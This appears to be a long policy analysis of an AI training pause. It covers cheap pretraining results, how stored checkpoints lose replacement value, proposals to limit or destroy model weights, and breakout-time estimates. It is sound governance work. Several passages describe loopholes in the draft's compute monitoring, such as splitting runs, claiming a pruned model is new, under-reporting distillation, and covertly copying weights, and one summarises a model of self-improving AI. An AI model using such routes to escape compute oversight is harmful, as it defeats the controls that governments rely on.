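The advantage is largest in the fields that matter most to Magic. I would not read much into the 127 for mathematics solutions. Kimi K3 wrote those solutions, and a model trained on more AI-written reasoning will predict such text better even if it is no better at mathematics.

The ratios are also sensitive to small differences in score. On private code, V4-Flash scored 0.206 and V4-Pro scored 0.202. On Magic's curve, that 0.004 gap corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in compute. An unfamiliar file format or a slightly unusual mix of programming languages could shift a score by that much.

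Magic's recipe can also be compared with more efficient ones than DeepSeek's. Magic cites efficiency gains over Kimi K2 of 2.5 times for Kimi K3 and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark. Its own gain over K2 is 31 to 58 times on code, papers and mathematics solutions, so its lead over the two newer recipes is probably still very large, between 9 and 23 times.

The $0.5 million covers the cost of one training run and excludes the research needed to learn how to do it. Magic trained a small model in late 2024, but its first attempts at larger ones kept failing in various ways, so it had to make training stable before making it efficient. The efficiency then came from tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied. For example, twenty-five improvements of 10% each would make training about eleven times as efficient. Many ideas that helped tiny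 models did not help large ones, so Magic could not find its recipe through small experiments alone.

### One researcher and a team of agents

Mirendil's result shows a reduction in the labor needed to train a model from scratch, more than in the compute. Two former Anthropic researchers, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, founded the company, which has about 20 staff. According to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a single Mirendil researcher working with AI agents pretrained a model of between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters in three and a half months. The cost was under $10 million, including the agents' tokens, data processing and all the research experiments. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3's final run would have cost $5.6 million, excluding the research behind it.

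The researcher started with an empty code repository and general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch. The agents wrote over 99% of the code, ran the experiments and tracked down the errors, while the researcher chose what to try, judged the results and stepped in at important moments. Mirendil used only public data, without distillation or synthetic text.

That makes it a cleaner example of training from scratch than Trinity Large, whose training text included trillions of synthetic tokens. It still isn't a pure example, because public code in 2026 presumably includes a lot that AI wrote. The agents were also existing models. If an agreement removed those models too, a violator would need human engineers to do the agents' work.

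The model, Mirendil-Base, is for code only. 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, reports that Mirendil tested the model on seven outside code repositories that were not in its training data. Its average error was 0.222, worse than Kimi K3's 0.193 but better than that of DeepSeek V4-Pro's base model and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron base. 字母榜 points out that the real gap to K3 is probably wider, because K3 had been through post-training, which usually makes a model worse at this test. The comparison also favors a code-only model, because general models must use some of their capacity for everything else.

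Mirendil has two larger models in training. In October, the one with 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters was 80% finished, and the one with 2 trillion to 10 trillion was 19% finished.

### What a cheap base model leaves undone

Magic's comparisons and Mirendil's test measure how well a base model predicts text. Neither shows how capable the model would be after post-training, which Mirendil had just begun in October. OpenAI's o1 scored far above GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss, so a violator who cheaply trained a new base model could still end up with a model much less capable than frontier models.

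In a small test by Cursor, a lower loss before reinforcement learning led to higher rewards after it, which gives some reason to expect the gains to carry over. But Cursor compared versions of one model. Magic's and DeepSeek's models differ in design and training text, so they may respond differently to reinforcement learning.

Broad knowledge is another gap, because Magic deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news, sports and facts about notable people. A violator who wanted a model only for programming or AI research might not care, but one who wanted to replace a general model would have to spend more than the $0.5 million on training.

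Cheap pretraining also makes the checkpoint of a finished model more worth keeping than that of a base model. If anyone can replace a base model for a few million dollars, most of a finished model's remaining value lies in its post-training, which Magic's savings do not make cheaper. Someone violating the pause could pretrain a new base model and use the old finished model as its teacher model.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

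Anthropic's figures suggest that frontier training also takes less compute than it used to. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier.

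California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for frontier models. Anthropic treated that number as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

机器之心 reports a stronger claim from Kaplan, that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A modest final run can therefore follow a very large research effort, which a limit on single runs would not cover.

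The announcement worried people who had hoped to enforce a slowdown by monitoring compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes post-training and said it seemed to be "really bad news" for most proposals of this kind. One of them, Plan A, would make developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that governments would be monitoring every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

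Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the same forum, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. By those estimates, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

Nesov's reply seems right about the present. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs starting at a hundredth of the compute level in Anthropic's statement, so a frontier run could use many times the banned amount and still fit McCandlish's description. But Magic matched V4-Pro with only about a fifth of the banned amount, so only the draft's monitoring would have covered that run.

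### How a checkpoint loses replacement value

A stored checkpoint stays as capable as it was, but the cost of producing an equally good one falls as methods improve. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, training that originally took *C* FLOP will cost this much to repeat after *t* years:

replacement cost = *C* / *g*^*t*

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about 3 for *g*, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about 6. For a checkpoint that took 10^26 FLOP, the replacement cost after two years is:

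- at *g* = 3, 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP
- at *g* = 6, 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

So the checkpoint loses 89% of its replacement value at the lower rate and 97% at the higher one. Hardware also gets cheaper by about 1.3 times a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, so the dollar cost of replacing the checkpoint would fall even faster if a violator could buy new chips.

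Nobody knows *g* precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. As a check on its own estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The median reduction was about tenfold a year, but individual reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

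A single figure for progress also combines gains from different sources. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, and could account for about a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. Of that, a factor of 352 came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The remaining gain is a little under tenfold, or about 25% a year. Any checkpoint worth keeping is already a transformer, so it can't lose value because of that switch. But Magic's results and Kimi K3's 2.5-fold gain over its predecessor are hard to reconcile with progress as slow as 25% a year.

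A checkpoint can save the same share of compute even when training a replacement from scratch takes less compute than it used to. Suppose the old model took 10^26 FLOP, and a violator wants one that would have taken 3 × 10^26 with the same methods. After two years at *g* = 3, a fresh run takes 3.3 × 10^25. If the new methods work equally well on the old weights, finishing from the checkpoint takes 2.2 × 10^25. The checkpoint still saves a third of the compute, though the amount saved has dropped from 10^26 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^25. But if the new methods require a new design, finishing from the old weights still takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, six times as much as starting again with the new ones.

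Better training text can improve old weights as well as new ones, and it may account for most of the progress in pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and the balance could differ at frontier scale. If it is similar, someone who continues training an old checkpoint could still use much of what developers have learned since it was saved.

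### If the agreement also restricts research

All of this assumes that methods keep improving during the pause. An agreement that also restricts research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, brings *g* closer to 1. At *g* = 1, a checkpoint loses no replacement value.

How far an agreement lowers *g* depends on what it restricts. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If *g* would otherwise be 6 and an agreement cut research compute by 90% but not research labour, progress would run at about 35% of its former speed and *g* would be about 1.9. Cutting labour by 90% as well would lower *g* to about 1.2.

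| Research during the pause | *g* | Cost of repeating 10^26 FLOP after two years | Time until that cost falls to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^26 | Never |
| Labour and compute cut by 90% | 1.2 | 7 × 10^25 | More than 25 years |
| Only compute cut by 90% | 1.9 | 2.8 × 10^25 | About 7 years |
| Unrestricted, lower estimate | 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| Unrestricted, higher estimate | 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |

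The middle rows are rough, because nobody has tested the model under cuts that deep. Limits on large experiments might slow progress more than the model implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers confined to small runs could easily discard such an idea. Automated research would speed progress up, since AI agents could replace some of the missing labour if they had enough chips to run on.

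Old checkpoints therefore keep their value longest under the most effective agreements, which also stop research. Training from scratch then stays expensive, and a surviving checkpoint remains a real shortcut for years. If research continues freely, a violator can soon replace a lost checkpoint cheaply, so destroying the weights would delay the violator only briefly.

### Methods known before the pause begins

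Restricting research cannot take away what people already know. If known methods are already *m* times as efficient as the ones behind a checkpoint, its replacement cost is lower from the first day:

replacement cost = *C* / (*m* × *g*^*t*)

For someone who has Magic's recipe, *m* is about 50 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Replacing that base model would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP at the start of the pause, and the same amount ten years later if research stopped completely. If every copy of V4-Pro's base were deleted, a violator with this recipe would have to spend about half a million dollars to replace it.

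Developers have already used most of the best methods on the newest frontier models, so *m* is lower for them. Nesov guesses that *m* is about 3 for Fable 5, and that replacing the model would therefore take 10^26 FLOP. For a model pretrained with those newer methods, *m* would be close to 1, and a pause on research would preserve nearly all of its replacement value.

*m* also depends on who breaks the agreement. A company that kept its training code, data and staff would have its full recipe from the start. A government working from published papers would have less of the recipe, and might find an old checkpoint useful long after a company like Magic had stopped needing it.

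Developers with better methods don't always train a new model from scratch. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by training Fable 5 for longer, although more efficient pretraining methods had become available in the meantime.

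## Two proposals for existing models in a pause: limit further training or destroy the weights

If research stops along with training, the surviving checkpoints keep most of their value, so a pause agreement needs a rule for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would leave the weights in use but limit how much further anyone could train them. An essay posted to an online forum in September 2026 argues for requiring owners to destroy the weights of their strongest models.

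### A lower limit for models that already exist

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 FLOP and those limits, a developer would have to give an international technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

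The second limit exists because of models that developers have already trained. By mid-2025, there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement can't stop people from using those models but can stop them from heavily modifying them, since heavy training needs many chips in one place.

This lower limit matters for several of the upgrades companies have made to old weights. Most of those upgrades would have been legal under the 10^24 limit alone.

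| Training | New compute (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, stage on software text | 5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, distillation | 7 × 10^22, or 1.8 × 10^23 with the teacher | Approval needed, or banned if running the teacher counts |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, continued pretraining | 2 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Trinity Large, finished from its public checkpoint | 5.5 × 10^23 | Banned |
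| Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining | 2.9 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Magic's match for DeepSeek V4-Pro, from random weights | 2 × 10^23 | Approval needed |

Magic's run and DeepSeek's update used about the same compute, but only the update would be illegal, because it started from old weights. To legally use more than 10^23 FLOP, a developer would have to start from scratch. Magic would also need permission for its methods, since runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list.

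The limit of 10^23 FLOP allows small models to train on more text than large ones. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, it is enough to train DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion more tokens, but Kimi K3 on only about 160 billion. Thomson Reuters could have repeated its training on 200 billion tokens of legal and other text with any model that has fewer than about 83 billion active parameters, if the inspectors agreed.

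The scheme is weakest at its lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins. Nvidia's training on software text, which clearly improved a model's programming, took about half that much compute, or somewhat more if the documents were long. Scher and colleagues set the threshold there partly because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. But those models used 10^22 FLOP for their entire training, so their apparent harmlessness is little evidence of what another 10^22 FLOP can do for a model that is already strong.

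### Continued pretraining and repeated runs

The draft defines pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters, and post-training as any run after that. All training of a model created before the agreement took effect also counts as post-training. So continued pretraining falls under the lower limit, even if it is ordinary text prediction on trillions of tokens.

The definitions are less clear about a model that inherits only part of an old one. A developer who prunes an old model, or copies its layers into a larger network, could argue that the result is new and claim the higher limit. A model trained from random weights to imitate an old one would be new on any reading, so its developer could use up to 10^24 FLOP.

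Generating synthetic text isn't a training run because it changes no weights, and the draft lets people keep running existing models. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because one group of machines can generate attempts while another updates the weights, as Cursor's did. A developer might claim that only the updates count as training. The technical body would still have some control over these methods. Its list of approved techniques covers data generation, network designs and training algorithms, and it could leave distillation or model-written text off that list.

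No clause adds successive runs together, so a literal reading would let a developer train old weights for 9 × 10^22 FLOP, stop, and begin again. Eleven such runs would use almost 10^24 FLOP. However, inspectors would have to approve each run and would probably notice the pattern. They could also treat a job that stops and restarts as a single run, since the definition covers any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are harder to police because nobody has to report them, though each would take the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored about a week.

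Approval is easier to get under another version of the same article, *Article IV* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. This version lets a training run go ahead if the international body doesn't respond within 30 days, although the body can give notice that it needs longer. An overworked staff could let a series of runs through without deciding to approve them.

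A secret project would ignore all these rules, but how they count legal training still matters if a government later breaks the agreement. Every approved run leaves a slightly better checkpoint, so a government that had permitted many small upgrades would start from the last of them. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting the technical body demand checkpoints from monitored runs and test the models' capabilities. In an emergency, the body's director could also lower the thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days without further approval.

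### A pause defined by breakout time

Leaving old models in use is reasonable only if none of them is already dangerous. Scher (2025) stated this condition in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out. Banning large training runs while allowing other uses made sense because, as far as Scher knew, nobody had trained a dangerous model. Once somebody had, an agreement would need different limits.

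According to the September 2026 essay, AI has come close to that line. The essay proposes deciding which models and chips to permit by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to develop dangerous AI from them. "Dangerous" here means AI that can improve itself without human help, or that could help someone attack people with a biological weapon such as a new virus. The proposal is based on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

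The essay recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years. Governments may need only one year to respond, but nobody can estimate AI progress precisely, so the longer target provides a margin for error. If the actual time turns out to be a third of the estimate, a three-year target still leaves one year, while a one-year target leaves four months. Progress may also speed up near the end, because better models help engineers build their successors. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous model could then take less time than the fifth before it.

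The essay's author believed that self-improving AI was only one to two years away at the September 2026 pace of progress. A pause that only froze the frontier would therefore fall short of the target. The essay proposes destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, though the author calls this choice a gut instinct and offers no calculation for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the same reasoning would now apply to those models too.

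Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips. In the essay's example, a pause that permits GPT-6 and *N* chips might be about as safe as one that permits twice as many chips but no model stronger than Fable 5. If training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, this assumes that a project starting from GPT-6 needs half as much further computing as one starting from Fable 5. The essay gives no evidence for that ratio. Measuring it would require knowing how much more training each model needs to become dangerous, and nobody has yet produced a model that dangerous.

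The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority in charge might order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back to the one before it. If someone published a model above the permitted level, the authority could no longer destroy it, so it would cut the permitted number of chips.

This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed cap, because the safe amount of training depends on the methods people know. But it would be difficult to negotiate. A company could lose its best product with each new estimate of the breakout time, so the company and its government would have strong reason to dispute the estimate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are also guesses, but an inspector can at least check whether a run exceeded 10^23 FLOP.

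### Published weights as a floor

Destroying a model's weights hinders someone violating the pause only if they can't get equally good weights elsewhere. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copies may be on private disks in many countries, and no government can recall them all. Destroying weights therefore helps only when the model is better than the best published one, and it sets a violator back only by the difference between the two.

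In late 2026, the floor is high. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and by the essay's estimate, open models were only six to eight months behind the best closed ones. If dangerous AI was one to two years beyond the frontier, destroying every closed model above the floor would have raised the breakout time to about 1.5 to 2.7 years at the industry's usual pace. That meets the essay's target of two to three years only on the more hopeful estimates, so tighter limits on chips would have to make up the difference.

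A hidden project would probably move more slowly than the whole industry, which would lengthen the delay. Replacing a frontier model can also require far more compute than replacing an open one, as Nesov's guess for Fable 5 and Magic's result for V4-Pro suggest.

Destroying only the newest models would delay a violator much less than destroying everything above the floor. If Anthropic deleted Fable 5.1 but kept Fable 5, a violator who obtained Fable 5 would have a base with almost the same pretraining loss, and would probably have to repeat mostly post-training. To get the full delay, an agreement would also have to cover older closed models and undisclosed internal models and intermediate checkpoints.

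Developers can also release more capable open models while governments negotiate. If one published the weights of a model as good as GPT-6 the week before an agreement took effect, destroying GPT-6 would achieve little. An agreement that relied on destroying weights would need to stop new releases first.

Both proposals accept that published weights cannot be recalled, so limiting further training is the only one of the two remedies available for those models. Destruction is an option only for the more capable closed models. The draft has no special rule for these and would let their owners keep the weights and sell access.

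### What destruction would cost and how anyone could check it

Scher and colleagues want to preserve today's safe uses of AI, and they count on this to attract governments. Countries that joined could keep running existing models on monitored chips. If members had to give up the best models, their businesses and public services would have to use older or published ones, and fewer countries might sign. Safety researchers would also lose the most capable models available for study, although the draft is meant to give them time to make advanced AI safe.

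Owners would probably also demand payment. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use eminent domain to take control of chips, with compensation. A similar approach might work for weights, but a price based on the cost of training would be far below what a leading model earns for its owner.

Treaties have required the destruction of dangerous or valuable things before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships that its members had to scrap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. A warship or a factory exists in one place, so inspectors can confirm that it is gone by watching workers dismantle it. But model weights can be copied, and watching a company erase its disks doesn't show whether a copy remains in another building.

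Someone could copy the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model's weights over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. The draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Other governments may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime, but that would not stop a copy sent over a network. The draft's other main ways of finding violations, such as satellite images, electricity use and sales records, can locate large groups of chips but not a file on a hard drive, so finding a copy would depend on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

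An agreement to destroy weights would also reward cheating. If the United States and China both promised to destroy their strongest weights and one secretly kept a copy, that country would have a head start that the other had given up. Each would suspect the other of keeping a copy.

Even incomplete destruction would have some value, because it would remove the copies that thieves, rogue employees or a later government could most easily reach. Anyone who kept a copy would also have to trust everyone who knew about it. Training a hidden copy much further would still require many chips, which inspectors are more likely to find than the copy itself. Destruction should therefore supplement chip monitoring, not replace it.

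### Keeping the chips

The draft also leaves existing chips intact, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this shortens the breakout time. A country that ignored the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly with hardware it already had. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues still prefer monitoring, because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and because the world would otherwise lose the benefits of running today's models.

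On these rough figures, removing the chips would delay a violator by a decade, while destroying the weights would delay it by only the six to eight months between closed and open models. But the two measures strengthen each other, because a violator with few chips would take longer to repeat the training behind a lost checkpoint.

The draft's other safeguards also focus on hardware. Governments could limit yearly chip production so that nobody builds up a large surplus. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The same clause covers other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) and gives chip-making machines as its example. The remaining members could argue that the phrase includes weights, but naming weights explicitly would be safer.

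### How existing laws count inherited compute

European and Californian lawmakers have already had to decide whether compute from earlier training counts towards a new model's total. Their thresholds determine which developers have to document, test and secure their models, but don't ban anything.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculate that total from the start of the large pretraining run and treat whatever the developer does afterwards as part of the same model. They aren't binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain V4-Pro, so another 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training would bring it to the EU threshold. Under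 the draft agreement, inspectors would look only at the size of the new run.

When a developer builds a new model from existing weights, for example by starting training from them, the compute used to produce those weights also counts. This rule would cover most of the enlarged models that the draft's definitions do not clearly cover.

Under the guidelines, a developer that trains on private synthetic text must count the compute used to generate all of it, even if it trains on only the best 10 of 100 samples. If the text is public, the developer doesn't count that compute, because developers may be unable to tell synthetic text from other public data. The compute used to train a distillation teacher doesn't count either. A developer could therefore train a student on the published output of very large models, use another large model as the teacher, and report a small total.

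According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it needs to document only its own changes and new data. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). According to another law firm, Freshfields, if the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models.

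A third of Kimi K2.5's pretraining compute (about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP) is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so an outsider like Cursor could use 20 times the draft agreement's limit before taking on a provider's duties. The allowance also grows with the original model's training compute, so those who start from the most heavily trained models can add the most training without new duties. That may suit a law meant to spare small businesses from paperwork, but in a pause the allowance would need to shrink as the original model's compute grows.

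A threshold of a third of the original compute is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which institutions quickly and materially changed a published model's abilities with a fairly small dataset and far less compute than that. DeepSeek's low-compute upgrade of V3 into R1 is a well-known example.

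California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, has no such exemption in its definition of a frontier model. Compute from the original training run counts toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and so does compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. If a company took a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and added 2 × 10^24, the result would be a frontier model, even though the new training was about 2% of the total. The definition doesn't mention synthetic text or distillation teachers.

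A pause agreement couldn't simply count all training this way. Training DeepSeek-V3 already took more than three times the draft's 10^24 FLOP, so a cap on the running total would forbid even light fine-tuning of it. A workable compromise would limit each set of weights and its descendants to a combined 10^23 FLOP of training after the agreement begins, no matter who does the training. Developers could still adapt old models but couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a large upgrade into several runs.

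## How much time a checkpoint would save a breakout

The designers of an agreement need to know how much sooner a violator could finish training with old weights than without them, whether the agreement limits those weights or requires their owners to destroy them. Nobody has measured this for a frontier model. A worked example with round numbers can still show which quantities matter, but its results are only illustrative.

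### A project with 1,000 chips

Suppose a hidden project has 1,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. Such a chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the figure that Denain and Wu (2026) use in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. In a real run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose the project gets 40% of that maximum:

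FLOP per day = 1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds = 3.4 × 10^22

At this rate, the project would pass the draft agreement's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of an old model in about three days.

Suppose also that the kept model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, roughly as much as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2.

| Goal | Days from scratch | Days from the checkpoint | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
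| Post-training upgrade costing 5% of the old pretraining | 92 | 4 | 95% |
| Successor needing five times the old compute | 439 | 351 | 20% |
| Successor needing ten times the old compute | 878 | 790 | 10% |

The 5% is close to what DeepSeek spent turning V3 into R1. For the two successors, the table assumes that every FLOP of old training counts in full.

If governments need a year to notice the project and stop it, the checkpoint often makes no difference to the outcome. With or without the old weights, the project has time to finish the upgrade but not the tenfold successor. The weights change the outcome only for targets that need between about 4.2 and 5.2 times the old model's compute.

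A stronger checkpoint would matter much more. Suppose a frontier model took 10^26 FLOP to train, which is more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 used. Repeating that training on 1,000 chips would take eight years. Starting from the checkpoint, an upgrade that needed 5% as much compute would take 146 days, and within a year the project could add about 12% to the model's original training compute. If that is enough to reach the forbidden capability, the checkpoint makes feasible a breakout that would otherwise be hopeless.

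That comparison assumes the project's methods are no better than those of the old model's developer. With Magic's recipe, matching DeepSeek V4-Pro's base model would take about six days on these chips, so having a copy of it would save at most that much time.

### A rule for larger successors

Old training rarely carries over in full. Let *A* be the compute that went into the old model, *B* the compute that the successor needs from scratch, and *f* the fraction of the old work that carries over. The project needs *B* without the checkpoint and *B* − *f* × *A* with it, so:

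share saved = 1 − (*B* − *f* × *A*) / *B* = *f* × *A* / *B*

The next table applies this rule to the same cluster and the model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Old work that carries over | Successor needs 2 times the compute | 5 times | 10 times | 100 times | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 88 |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 44 |
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 9 |

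The share saved falls as the target gets more ambitious, but the number of days saved stays the same along each row because it depends only on how much old work carries over and how fast the project can compute. With 100 chips instead of 1,000, the 88 days saved become 878.

*f* probably falls as the target grows. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* found that the head start from old training shrank as the new training got longer. A project aiming for a hundredfold successor would therefore probably save fewer days than one aiming for a twofold successor. If the old weights are a hindrance, the project can ignore them and start from scratch, so the saving never falls below zero.

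Measured values of *f* range from 0.3% to about 100%. At 0.3%, which probably undervalues the old model, the checkpoint would save about six hours.

### Real training runs take longer

The closest real match to the example is Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe training it on 1,024 H100 chips at 41% utilization. At the speed they report, the main pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 32 days on the whole cluster. It took the equivalent of 40 days (9.5 days on half the chips and 35 days on all of them), partly because of crashes.

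The same delays would extend the example's 88 days to about 110. DeepSeek reports that pretraining V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours, which would be 111 days on 1,000 chips. V3 used slightly more compute than the example.

Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the finished reasoning model, with 47 days spent on the base model and 9 on post-training. Starting from the finished base model would have saved 84% of that time, well below the 95% in the example.

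One reason is that reinforcement learning uses chips poorly. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that the chips updating Olmo 3's weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time while other chips generated attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning gets 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed in their main text, and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, the example's upgrade would take 18 days instead of 4, and the checkpoint would save 83% of the time. (DeepSeek's figure for R1 counts chip-hours, which already include the waiting, so for an upgrade like R1 the shorter time still holds.)

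After the first release, the Allen Institute continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and got a better model. That took about 113,000 chip-hours, which 1,000 chips would supply in less than five days. But more chips might not shorten such a run proportionally, because each update has to wait for the model to finish generating long attempts.

### Forethought's model of repeated retraining

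So far this section describes a breakout as a single training run. A project might instead need several generations of models, each helping to build the next, and the time spent retraining would add up. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow an AI that improves itself.

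The note's main calculation begins on the day a developer finishes an AI that can do all AI research without people. Training it took 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, and the same computing power then goes into improving it. At first, methods double in efficiency in about a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025, and the pace rises as the AI improves. Davidson counts the months until the equations give infinite capability, though a real system would reach some limit sooner.

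This takes about 5 months if every new method immediately improves the existing AI, as better prompting, better use of tools and perhaps fine-tuning do. It takes about 16 months if the AI needs more training to benefit from new methods. Other settings gave a similar ratio, such as 8 months to 27.

In the slower version, which Davidson calls "retraining", the AI continues training from its existing weights. Half of the computing power is used to search for better methods and half to train the AI further, so new training adds to old. At the start, each new FLOP adds one unit to a stock of 10^29. After 60 days, methods are four times as efficient and each new FLOP adds four units, but the better methods don't increase the value of the old stock. The total therefore grows slowly at first, reaching 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200.

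The gap between 5 and 16 months is thus a poor estimate of how much time a checkpoint would save, because the developer keeps the first AI in both versions and some of the gap comes from halving the computing power available for research. Another researcher, Ege Erdil, made a version in which every model starts from scratch, but Davidson's note gives no results from it. Losing the first AI would delay the developer by at least the 100 days needed to train it again, since that AI does all the research.

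Davidson also made a simpler calculation, in which retraining makes the acceleration take only about 20% longer. Suppose methods have to double in efficiency five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training runs must also take half as long. The developer can halve their length with a sixth doubling, by using it to train an equally good model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute.

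The results differ because the two calculations assume different training times when research becomes fully automated. The simpler one assumes that research speeds up gradually and that developers shorten their training runs along the way. The other assumes that a run still takes 100 days when full automation arrives, so training delays research that is already moving very fast. When Davidson assumed a first run of 30 days, the result fell from 16 months to 10.

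A small project under a compute cap is far from either case. The first AI in the model needs no human researchers. But IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that none of the research work Anthropic measured was fully automated as of August 2026. Claude led about 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February, so this difference may not last.

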